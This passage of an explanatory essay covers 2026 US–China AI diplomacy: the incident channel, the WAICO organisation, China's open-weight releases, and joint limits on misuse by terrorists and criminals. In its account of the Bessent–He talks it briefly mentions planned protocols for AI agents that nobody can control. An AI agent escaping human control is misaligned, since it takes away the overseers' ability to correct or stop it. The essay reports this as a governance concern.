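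Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to run larger experiments, which would make it easier to notice. But AI systems may soon do much of the research, and inspectors can't interview copies of a model if they don't know those copies exist.

Scher and colleagues recognise that there is no political will for their agreement. They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with hotlines, shared information and joint standards for testing open-weight models. The United States and China took a few small steps in that direction during 2026.

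### The US–China talks of 2026

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. American officials worried that criminals or terrorists might use such a model against banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models out of the hands of "non-state bad actors", according to TechCentral. He added that he didn't think the discussions would be happening if China were ahead.

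Bessent then met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and negotiated for 12 hours. They formally named the talks the USA-China AI Dialogues and agreed to meet again in Shenzhen two months later. Bessent wanted an "incident line" so that each government could contact the other quickly if something went wrong. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that the next step would be to define shared protocols for AI agents that nobody can control, and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. The plan from May had evidently not yet been carried out. The Chinese side called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which is standard diplomatic language and reveals little.

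Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and approved a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports Trump saying that the United States was ahead by at least a year and was "not going to be putting on brakes". If he believes the lead is that long, he has little reason to trade it for an agreement. UK AISI's estimate suggests the lead is much shorter, at least in hacking.

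On 10 November Bessent said he expected Shenzhen to result in the two sides exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest the talks came to addressing open weights, because both governments could at least use a shared test to learn what a model like K3.1 Pro can do before its developer publishes it. But exchanging practices doesn't oblige anyone to delay a release.

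Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its limits on renting chips abroad. The main result, which Bessent announced the next day, was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should start without a human, The Straits Times reported. China's state news agency said Xi had called for joint work to "prevent security risks associated with AI", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent did not mention the protocol on non-state actors. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

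After three summits, the two countries had an incident channel, a regular dialogue and a principle about military decisions. None of these covers models people have already downloaded or limits the release of new ones. But if a gang used K3 to attack banks in both countries, each government could use the channel to tell the other that it wasn't responsible and to compare evidence. This would help only if the two sides believed each other, which they have rarely done about hacking.

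### WAICO and China's interest in open release

China has also set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries signed an agreement to create in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela as well. The United States did not join, and had already rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

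WAICO's stated aims are broadly to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These aims don't limit what a member's developers may publish or specify how members should treat non-members. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, compares WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded to lend money to developing countries. WAICO's main benefit is access to models rather than loans, and China already gives everyone most of that access by letting them download the models.

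Moonshot announced K3 on the day the countries signed. The next day Xi urged his audience in Shanghai to "encourage open-source" but also warned about AI in the same speech, according to The Wire China. CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* points out that neither Xi's speech nor the announcement of WAICO explicitly committed China to open models. The Chinese government has kept its freedom to change course, as its draft export controls in October showed.

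China has several reasons to keep releasing model weights for now. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists prestige, influence, and the chance to undercut American companies that charge for their models among them. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares open release with Huawei's expansion in telecoms and argues that China gives away the weights to sell the products and services around them. Open release has also continued even though, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observers have expected the government to force developers to close their models since DeepSeek's success in January 2025.

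Other countries now depend on these releases. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it appeared in March 2026. The Japanese government helped pay for it, and it turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's main national model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. If China and the United States agreed to stop publishing their best models, some of the first complaints might come from friendly democracies.

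The American government would have to change its policy as well. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) observe that both countries' official AI plans call for developing open models. Each wants the rest of the world to build on its technology, so each would worry that the other might use a pause to win users.

### What the two powers could enforce together

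Terrorism is the easiest subject for the two governments to act on jointly. Neither wants a private group to make a biological weapon, and preventing it would not weaken either government in its competition with the other. They could jointly propose a resolution like UN Security Council Resolution 1540 that covers DNA suppliers and companies that host models. Even if the resolution failed, an agreement between the two would cover a large part of the DNA market, and it would also work against people who already have a released model.

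China could do a lot about North Korea if it were willing. American prosecutors have said that some North Korean hackers worked from Chinese cities, and China could arrest such people or send them home. It could also refuse to sell North Korea chips or rent it servers. But China tolerated North Korea's nuclear weapons to avoid a crisis on its border, and it has less reason to risk one over thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges.

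Criminal gangs fall in between. Both countries could deny them servers and freeze their money, and both would benefit. But some hackers work for themselves and for a government at different times, and no government is likely to hand over people it might want to use.

To limit new releases, the two governments would have to start with their own developers. A common rule could forbid publishing the weights of any model whose capabilities in biology or hacking exceeded an agreed level. It would cover nearly all the leading developers and would last perhaps a couple of years, on the MIRI estimate, before someone elsewhere caught up. A narrow rule about biology has a better chance of being adopted than one about hacking, because hacking skill is hard to separate from the programming skill that both countries want.

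The next developer to catch up may well be French or Japanese. Sanctions and sabotage would be inappropriate against Mistral, which operates legally in an allied country. A better response would be to offer the French government chips, access to the strongest closed models and a say in setting the rule, in return for applying the same limit. The Montreal Protocol brought in reluctant countries with a similar mix of payments and trade restrictions.

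Third countries would also consider how the two powers had behaved. Chinese groups carried out many of the best-documented attacks with released models, and Trump has ruled out slowing American developers. The two governments' demands for restraint would be much more convincing if both had already turned down a profitable release.
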